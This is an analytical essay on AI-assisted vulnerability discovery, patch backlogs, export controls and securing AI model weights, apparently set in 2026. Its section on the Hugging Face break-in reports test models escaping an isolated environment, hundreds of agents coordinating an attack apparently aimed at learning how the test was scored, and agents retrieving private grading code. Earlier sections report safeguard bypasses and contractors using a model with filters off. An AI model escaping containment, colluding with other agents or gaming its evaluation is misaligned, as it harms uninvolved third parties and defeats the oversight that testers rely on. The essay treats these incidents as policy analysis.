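On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos to find flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. The 12 launch partners were all American and included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

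Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used the launch as a natural experiment. He compared the 12 launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms could not get the model because Anthropic had barred all companies under Chinese control since September 2025. If both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing, any difference in growth is the effect of access.

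He estimates that the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by a factor of about 2.19 relative to those of the Chinese firms (0.784 on a natural-log scale). A Glasswing firm had been disclosing about 29 flaws a month, so this meant about 36 more each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as flaws that a crash reveals.

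The increase seems to come from new discoveries rather than a backlog of old reports, because the median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Before getting access to Mythos, the average firm's own staff found about four of its published flaws per month. Afterwards, they found 32. But this explains only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, and most of that growth came from people who had no credited flaws in 2024. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos, so publicly available models may have contributed.

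After the launch, established outside researchers shifted their work to other companies' code. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other companies outside China. Firms that never had the model may therefore have received some of the benefit, although part of the fall in reports to the Glasswing firms could be the continuation of a decline that began in 2025.

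Chinese firms are an awkward comparison because even the 27 best-known ones disclosed only about five flaws a month each, and they work under China's reporting law. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened its rules around the time of the launch, and he found no effect when he repeated the analysis with a launch date one year earlier. He also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China and found an increase of only about 40 percent. He ended that comparison in May 2026 because some of the 26 may have got access in June. The gap with the Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months, at 27 and then 68 percent above its February level, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

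### Why the share of zero-days fell

Before the launch, attackers were already exploiting about 1.2 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws when the firms disclosed them. After it, that share fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese firms, to roughly 0.35 percent, and by about 60 percent relative to the large firms outside China.

The share of disclosed flaws that were zero-days fell, but the number of zero-days did not change, so the decline doesn't show that Mythos prevented attacks. Together, the 13 firms had been disclosing about 380 flaws a month, of which about four were zero-days. If they add 470 flaws that nobody was exploiting, the same four zero-days are among 850 flaws, and their share drops from 1.1 percent to 0.5 percent even though no attack was stopped. Mosk also notes this dilution, and because his estimates rest on 13 firms, he calls the decline "suggestive rather than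 established".

A real fall in zero-days might take longer to appear, since attackers had probably prepared most of that summer's exploits before April. Mosk also found no rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploited within three months, which is some reassurance that hundreds of extra disclosures didn't help attackers find targets. He could rule out a doubling, but not a moderate increase.

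He also checked whether repairs were taking longer. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, records when it reports each flaw to the maker and when the maker fixes it. The Glasswing firms took no longer to fix flaws than before, and the figures rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The organisations that package Linux for users also kept up, with a median delay of one day.

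These measurements leave out every flaw that a maker had found but not yet fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. The 13 firms disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, and at that rate it would take 21 months to publish the flaws found in that first month. The two figures may not cover the same organisations, but the gap is so large that many flaws must have been waiting to be fixed or disclosed.

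The study's main limit is that Mosk could not see whether anyone installed the patches. His results describe what makers did, and he says they do not measure the security of software in use. If makers fix 470 more flaws a month but a hospital installs none of the patches, the hospital is no safer, and attackers can learn of 470 more flaws each month in products it may be running.

### The remediation queue

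Suppose a company learns of 100 flaws in its systems each week and can fix 120. If AI doubles the number it learns of to 200, the backlog grows by 80 a week, or 4,160 in a year. If the company fixes flaws in the order it learns of them, a flaw found at the end of that year will wait about 35 weeks.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, built a mathematical model of this situation. The queue stays under control only while discovery speeds up by less than

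repair capacity ÷ usual arrivals

which is 120/100, or 1.2, for this company. Only genuine flaws that need work count as arrivals. If half of the 200 reports turned out to be false or harmless, the company could still cope, provided that it could tell which half. Faghani assumes that this gets harder under pressure, so that an overloaded team starts leaving serious flaws behind trivial ones.

Arrivals will stay at 200 a week only if programmers keep adding flaws at that rate. A faster search first finds the flaws that have accumulated over the years, and after that it can find only new ones. If arrivals fell back to 100 a week after the first year, the company would reduce its backlog by 20 a week and clear it four years later. Attackers could use the unfixed flaws in the meantime.

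Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems, with AI finding flaws eight times as fast. In a network built around a few hubs, doubling repair capacity left the overall risk at 0.66, on a scale the model defines. Weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent left it at 0.83, and doing both brought it to 0.62. The paper's abstract promotes separating systems more strongly than these figures justify. All the inputs are invented, so a real company can't use the results to decide whether to spend first on repair capacity or on separation.

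*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue. Each flaw leaves the queue when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it, whichever comes first. In this model, successful attacks can increase even if AI speeds up both sides equally. Suppose there are 100 flaws a week and attackers exploit 2 percent of them before they are patched. That makes two successful attacks a week. If everything happens twice as fast, attackers still exploit 2 percent, but there are now 200 flaws a week and four successful attacks. The increase can be more than proportional, because a longer queue in the model also spreads the same repair staff over more flaws and gives attackers more to choose from.

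Researchers checked their model against more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software. The volunteers and companies that maintain this software fix many flaws quickly, but a few stay open for a very long time and keep the backlog high. When the researchers replayed the data with an algorithm that adjusted the repair effort from week to week, the average number of open flaws fell by more than 90 percent on the same total budget. A real team can't expand and shrink so freely, but the result suggests that some of the backlog comes from poor timing as well as too little money.

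When a large software company fixes a flaw, the patch adds to its customers' backlogs, because each customer must test and install it.

### Organisations with old systems and few staff

Many of those customers were behind on security before AI arrived. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Murphy and Stone, calls them trailing-edge organisations. They depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Some bet, fairly sensibly, that no attacker would bother with them.

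AI weakens that bet by making attacks cheaper. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting a $10,000 ransom from a small firm, the attempt is worth $500 on average. That doesn't justify $3,000 of a specialist's time, but it does justify $100 of computing. In 1972 James Anderson's panel put the cost of an attack at just under $3,000. The NCSC later estimated that a full attempt by an AI model to attack a realistic simulated network cost about £65, although no public model had yet completed that attack.

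Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to have exploits ready sooner. In Faghani's model, the time a system is exposed equals the time taken to install a patch minus the time taken to produce a working exploit, or zero if the patch comes first. The table shows how exposure changes if AI cuts the time taken to produce an exploit from 20 days to two.

| Time to install a patch | Days exposed if an exploit takes 20 days | Days exposed if an exploit takes 2 days |
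|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 12 |
| 30 days | 10 | 28 |
| 180 days | 160 | 178 |

The change barely affects the slowest organisation, which was already exposed nearly all the time and relied on attackers' lack of interest. The one that installs patches within two weeks, a pace many auditors would praise, goes from complete safety to almost two weeks of danger. Murphy and Stone conclude that weak organisations will need to become faster than today's best, and to use software that can withstand more.

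Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, are less gloomy about the attacks seen so far. These mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services that nobody should have connected to the internet. In their view, AI had not yet enabled attackers to break into organisations that had dealt with the basics. A ban on factory passwords is therefore still worthwhile, but it would not stop attackers who use a model that can find new flaws in a firewall, and such models existed by mid-2026.

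AI can also help small organisations defend themselves. Companies that monitor other firms' networks told researchers that AI had cut the time they need to investigate an incident from hours to minutes, and a town's water utility could buy such a service. But someone at the utility would still have to act on the service's warnings, and AI can't install a patch on a hospital scanner before the manufacturer has approved it.

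### Countries without the best models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Anthropic extended Glasswing abroad, the US government showed how easily it could cut off foreign defenders. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos or its more widely available Fable model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. According to press reports, someone had found a way round the safeguards that kept users from the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

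Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners, and on 1 July foreign users got Fable back with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. France's president said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

The Commerce Department had a reasonable argument for using export controls to restrict a tool that finds unknown flaws in every major operating system, since the foreign persons restricted would include attackers. But such a control treats a hospital in Lyon the same as a hacker in Pyongyang. Export limits on encryption hurt ordinary users in a similar way in the 1990s.

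A country that distrusts such access could in principle build its own model. When the United States kept the power to deny others its satellite navigation signal, its longtime allies in Europe built Galileo. Building an alternative is harder with AI, because two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, share facilities and keep open-weight models running on their own computers. No outsider can switch off a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, but it is weaker than the American models, and attackers can download it too.

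Chinese companies have never had access to Mythos. The UK institute estimated that the best Chinese models of spring 2026 performed like American ones from four to seven months earlier. This may suit American intelligence agencies, but the flaws that Chinese companies miss are also in products used outside China. Mosk's Chinese group includes TP-Link, whose routers are common in American homes, and Volt Typhoon hid its traffic by routing it through that kind of equipment.

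### The outages of November 2026

Installing patches faster has its own risk, because any change can break something. Four large failures within about a week made this risk a political issue in the United States. Most users of Microsoft's online email lost their mailboxes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country, banks had system problems, and a classified NSA communications network went down.

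Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress on 18 November that the disruptions were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", although many people had suspected an attack (Associated Press, *Takeaways from Mullin's House testimony on cyber outages*, 2026). Other coverage also says officials blamed routine maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, 2026). Clayton said that organisations were patching and upgrading more often because of advances in computing, and that Americans should expect some trouble as a result, particularly where old and new equipment share a network (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, 2026).

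The two failures with detailed explanations support only part of this. At the FAA, a contractor's installation of a new router at a radio site in Arkansas set off a flood of messages, according to Global News' *Faulty router installation, fibre optic flaw caused U.S. ground stop, FAA says* (2026). About 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds overwhelmed ageing equipment, and 17 of the 22 main control centres became unstable. The ground stop lasted more than four hours. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractor blamed two incompatible types of router and a recent switch from copper wire to fibre, while the router's maker said the device had worked as the installer configured it. None of these accounts mentioned a security patch.

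Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in Windows. The defect surfaced during peak North American demand, after planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use and traffic from the Teams chat program had moved to the remaining ones. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026), the company's preliminary review had listed a software fix as one cause. That fix had begun rolling out more than three months before, and nobody has identified it as a security patch.

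So the outages are much better evidence that organisations have reason to fear patches, and so delay them, than that AI-driven patching is already breaking things. If one change in 1,000 causes a serious failure, an organisation that makes 50 changes a month can expect a failure every 20 months. At 200 changes a month, it can expect one every five months, even if its staff are as careful as before. The FAA was modernising an old network, as auditors had long urged, and still ended up grounding flights across the country.

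CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, thought that talk of an AI "vulnpocalypse" had distracted people from planning for a bad patch or a failed upgrade (quoted in Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). Such planning means trying a change on a few machines first and being able to undo it. Large cloud companies usually do both, but a water utility with one control system has no spare to test on. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses with ageing systems to struggle as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

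### Large vendors and everyone else

AI probably favours the defender in products such as Chrome, Windows and the iPhone. Their makers have the source code, early access to the best models and engineers to check the results, and they can send a patch to most users within days. AI may also help them remove whole classes of flaws, as DeepMind's proofs for Signal suggest. But nobody has yet shown that fewer attacks on these products succeed. Mosk measured more discoveries and steady repairs, but no change in the number of zero-days, while attackers had no access to Mythos.

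Outside that group, AI probably favours the attacker, but no one has done for water utilities or small hospitals what Mosk did for software companies. The argument rests instead on queue models, the falling price of an attack, and reports such as CISA's that attackers had used AI tools in "numerous" incidents in 2026. It may be too pessimistic if more small organisations move to services that a competent supplier patches for them, though they would then depend on that supplier, as federal agencies depend on Microsoft.

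How much defenders gain from their head start depends on how long it lasts and how quickly they can install patches. If downloadable models catch up in four to seven months, a phone maker has plenty of time to find a flaw, fix it and update nearly all its phones before most attackers have a comparable tool. A factory that installs patches only at its annual shutdown will often not have fixed the same flaw by then.

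## Protecting AI models and the data centres that run them

Defenders would lose their head start at once if someone stole the best model. An AI model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. AI companies keep their weights on commercial systems, which are exposed through the same kinds of flaws, suppliers and staff as Equifax and OPM were.

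### What there is to steal

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to pay for training. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), so $1 million of computing would have produced about 150 billion words.

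A company can't recall a stolen model. It can close a customer's account, add a filter, or switch a model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but none of this affects a copy on someone else's computers. The thief can also retrain the copy so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. A company can change a stolen password or patch a flaw, but once someone has stolen a model's weights, it can only wait for the model to become obsolete.

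Model weights have leaked before. In 2023 somebody posted online a model that Meta had given to selected researchers, and in 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks came from people who had permission to use the model.

Weights do give the defender one advantage, their size. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, copying it would take about six hours over a connection running at a billion bits a second, but more than eight months at a million bits a second. The slower connection could still carry about 20,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for a research group but far too little for a chatbot with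 hundreds of millions of users.

Training methods are much smaller. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that people can pass on some of them in a brief conversation or learn them by looking at a screen. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, he had copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account, covering Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres.

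AI companies also hold their users' conversations, which can include medical questions and business plans. Their computing clusters are targets too, because an intruder could use or damage them, or tamper with a model during training. A model's discoveries may now be worth stealing as well. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that unpublished findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

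### From the training cluster to the customer

During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of specialised chips, and the cluster regularly saves a full copy of them in case something fails. Each saved copy is worth stealing, and the system that stores it runs largely on bought or free software.

Many servers contain a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) lists this computer among the threats to an AI data centre. An intruder who takes it over may be able to control the server without touching the main operating system.

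Researchers need the model to test and improve it. A speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk about data centres, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, though this was becoming less common. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access, while others thought this limit unnecessary or impractical. If each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of helping a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one of them will do so that year is 3 percent with 30 people and 63 percent with 1,000.

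When the model goes on sale, the company copies the weights to more data centres, some of which belong to cloud providers. Encryption protects a copy on a disk or in transit, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate an answer. *Confidential computing* reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the idea but did not think it was ready for full-scale use in 2024. Two years later, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and the makers of such chips did not promise protection against physical attacks.

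Outside contractors can be a security risk even when they never handle a model's weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few workers at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and shut off the access within 90 minutes. The workers did not take any weights.

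### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and storming the building, and found real examples of the great majority. It then described five security levels, each adding to the measures of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures added | Independent layers of defence |
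|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A second login step, access logs, regular patching | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing | 4 |
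| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

The layers show why RAND thought the higher levels would cost so much. If every layer stops half of the attacks that reach it, two layers let through 25 percent, four let through about 6 percent and eight let through 0.4 percent. But these figures hold only if the layers fail independently. Eight layers that run the same version of Linux may share a flaw, and one dishonest administrator may have access to several.

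The specialists largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but much less about the higher levels. Some believed that level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power. There is little public evidence to settle this, since a state that steals a model has good reason to keep the theft secret. The levels are therefore based on informed opinion rather than measurement, and RAND offered them as a guide, not a standard for certifying companies.

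RAND called level 5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Some of the required hardware did not exist, and nobody knew how to give the public access to a model while meeting every requirement. A company also can't search foreign intelligence files when it hires an engineer, or easily find out which of its suppliers a foreign agency has infiltrated.

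### Planning for level 5

In March 2025 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, began working out how to reach the top security level. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drew on advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and from Rob Joyce, who had defended the NSA's right to keep some flaws secret. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

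Their design uses a network with no internet connection. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, that run only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent anyone from copying the weights quickly, even if every other protection failed. Staff could send larger amounts only on encrypted storage devices, which would make it hard to train one model across several distant sites. Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a single flaw could not expose it.

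Thiergart and colleagues admit they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough, whether encryption can protect long-distance links from the most capable states, or whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material in training data. They want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding they need it. Companies would have to start preparing much earlier, because secure buildings and new chips take years.

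Official standards are less advanced. Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, published in July 2026, covers only the computing environment, leaving buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to other work. Private companies don't have to follow it. A NIST workshop that month also included talks on the level 5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a framework for whole data centres (NIST, 2026).

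### What AI companies have promised and shown

Leading AI companies publish policies that say what they will do as their models become more dangerous. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that every company it had studied promised to protect weights against increasingly capable thieves, though some promises demand more than others. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy recommended security at roughly RAND's level 2 for models that would greatly help hackers, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. DeepMind also warned that its precautions would do society less good if other companies did not take similar ones.

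In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures for its strongest models, including approval by two people for some actions and early limits on outgoing data. It said these did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic again excluded skilled insiders and states with new zero-days, and said no leading developer could yet stop them. A security specialist who reviewed that report in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) pointed out another gap, which was that some of Anthropic's monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters.

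In December 2026 the Financial Times reported RAND assessments that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, as saying that they are "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had not seen its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact level, but Anthropic's own report supports the main conclusion that a capable state could probably break in. Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen either company's weights.

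The companies are trying to improve. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks to work on protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay in January (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The main worry was that the model might hack into other systems without permission, not that someone might steal it, but the delay shows that a company can put security before speed.

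### Copying a model by questioning it

A competitor can imitate a model without access to its weights. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. If the strong model costs $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $25,000. The developer still needs a decent model to start from and the computing power to train it. Distillation also produces only an imitation, which may be weaker, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief the original model.

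Distillation is also harder to prevent by securing a data centre, because it uses the answers the company sells. The company can limit how many questions each customer can ask, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, or hide some of the model's reasoning. But Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a competitor can buy conversations with the model from third parties instead of asking the questions itself.

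In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The Next Web reported that the agencies' advisory named six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. China threatened countermeasures if the United States restricted Chinese models.

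The advisory did not accuse these firms of stealing weights. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and doing this with a competitor's answers mainly breaks that company's terms of service. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official considered distillation the main reason China had narrowed America's lead, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers considered it one of several. If the official is right, even protecting the weights perfectly would preserve only part of that lead.

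### The Hugging Face break-in

Most of RAND's measures keep people out, but by 2026 companies also had to contain their own models. On 16 July Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that an automated attacker had got into its systems. A few days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned down, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models escaped and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed at finding out how the test was scored. In a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted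 in November, OpenAI also said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

Woodward and Rogoyski think the many news reports that described the models as having gone rogue shift the blame away from the people who turned down the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They are largely right, because Hugging Face would have been safe if the isolation had worked, whatever the models were trying to do. But the models' behaviour still matters, because it determines how strong the isolation has to be. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests, admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour.

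OpenAI conceded in August that it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case may help establish how much care a company owes to strangers when it tests a model that can hack.

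Two House subcommittees held a hearing on 2 December. Democrats, who take control of the House in January, promised investigations and new rules (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Republicans wanted to use existing laws first. One difficulty is that the main federal hacking law requires someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and often nobody had told the agents to break in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that the law could still hold people responsible for careless choices because people had designed the test environments and supervised the tests.

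### How AI companies compare with earlier software makers

AI companies have a stronger incentive to protect their weights than Equifax had to protect other people's data, because a thief would take their most valuable property. But they also compete to release the best model first, and isolating researchers from the internet slows them down. A measure that slowed research by a tenth would set a company back more than five weeks a year. A company will hesitate to accept that delay if its rivals do not, just as software makers once hurried to ship and left security for a later version.

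Customers put little pressure on AI companies to improve security. They can compare two models' answers in an afternoon but can't inspect either company's data centres, so they know no more about the security of what they are buying than the buyers of Windows 2000 did. They also have less reason to care than those buyers had, because a stolen model still works for the people who pay for it.

If criminals obtained a model like Mythos without its safeguards, much of the harm would be another externality, falling on hospitals and water utilities that had never bought anything from Anthropic.

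Security evaluation is weaker than it was under the Orange Book, when evaluators at least had the design documents. AI companies receive no official grade, and Anthropic says the people behind the best-known assessment of its security had no access to its systems. A company could also adopt every measure on RAND's list and still have one program that, like movemail, lets an intruder bypass them.

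Governments also want powerful models for their own hackers. In September 2026 China's minister of state security described Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability (Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He presented this as a threat to China, but his ministry could obviously use such models too. American agencies have good reason to keep the models away from China, so they are more clearly on the defenders' side than in the past. They still face a conflict, because a flaw that the NSA keeps secret in a common firewall or server may also leave an American AI data centre open to Chinese spies.

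In other ways AI companies are much better placed to secure their systems than most of the organisations that have failed to do so. Only a few companies make the leading models, so a regulator could inspect all of them, which would be impossible with thousands of water utilities. These companies can pay specialists more than any government does. They also run the models themselves or through large cloud providers, so they can fix a flaw without waiting for a hospital to install a patch. Google and Apple used similar control to make phones safer.

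That control also has a drawback, because a single theft of the weights gives the thief everything the model can do, much as one stolen Microsoft key opened mailboxes across the government. Once a company publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot does, it can no longer control who has them.

### What the law requires

No general federal law requires American AI companies to protect their model weights. The law punishes people like Ding who steal trade secrets, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about its security. But a company that makes no promises about security and loses only its own property usually doesn't have to report the theft. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read messages on OpenAI's internal forum in early 2023, and that OpenAI had told neither the public nor the FBI. The company kept the breach private because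 it believed the hacker had taken no customer data and had no ties to a foreign government.

In November 2026 three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, objected at the December hearing that a rule might take two or three years to write, and that the technology would look entirely different by then. His objection is a good argument against specifying particular chips or software, but a weak one against requiring outside tests or reports of stolen weights.

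Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must explain, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights, and developers that don't follow it risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum level of security, and a theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. A company could therefore lawfully keep secret that a foreign agency had copied its model, as long as the agency hurt nobody with it.

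The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most capable models in the EU have had to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure to an "adequate" level, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to comply. Companies that follow it must defend at least against insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is close to RAND's level 3, and report a theft of weights within five days. The Act is less clear about models that a company uses only in its own research, which may be the ones most worth stealing.

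### Should the state guard the models?

Anne Neuberger, the White House official who concluded that voluntary practices failed against Salt Typhoon, thinks AI companies should "be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to give these companies classified threat assessments and expert help. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach level 5.

Some people want the state to go beyond helping companies and run the protection itself, or even the data centres. They argue that only a government can check job applicants against intelligence files, post armed guards with legal powers, and learn from its own spies which company a foreign agency plans to attack. A government could also pay for protection that benefits the whole country, which a company has too little reason to buy. If a foreign state is willing to spend $1 billion on one theft, a private company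 would struggle to stop it alone.

But governments have often guarded their own secrets badly. The NSA lost the tools that made WannaCry possible, and OPM lost the files that a clearance system depends on. Clearances would also exclude many foreign researchers and might keep others waiting for months. A government that controls the data centres could use the models to watch its own citizens or deny allies access to the models, as happened briefly in June 2026. RAND warned that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

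The arguments for government help are stronger than those for government control. Vetting, threat warnings and outside testing would address the main weaknesses that RAND and the SL5 Task Force identified, and none requires the state to hold the model weights. The companies would still have to accept slower research, and probably won't unless the law makes their competitors do the same. If a government waits for proof of a theft before acting, it would be too late to protect the stolen model, and might need several more years to build a data centre that could protect the next one.
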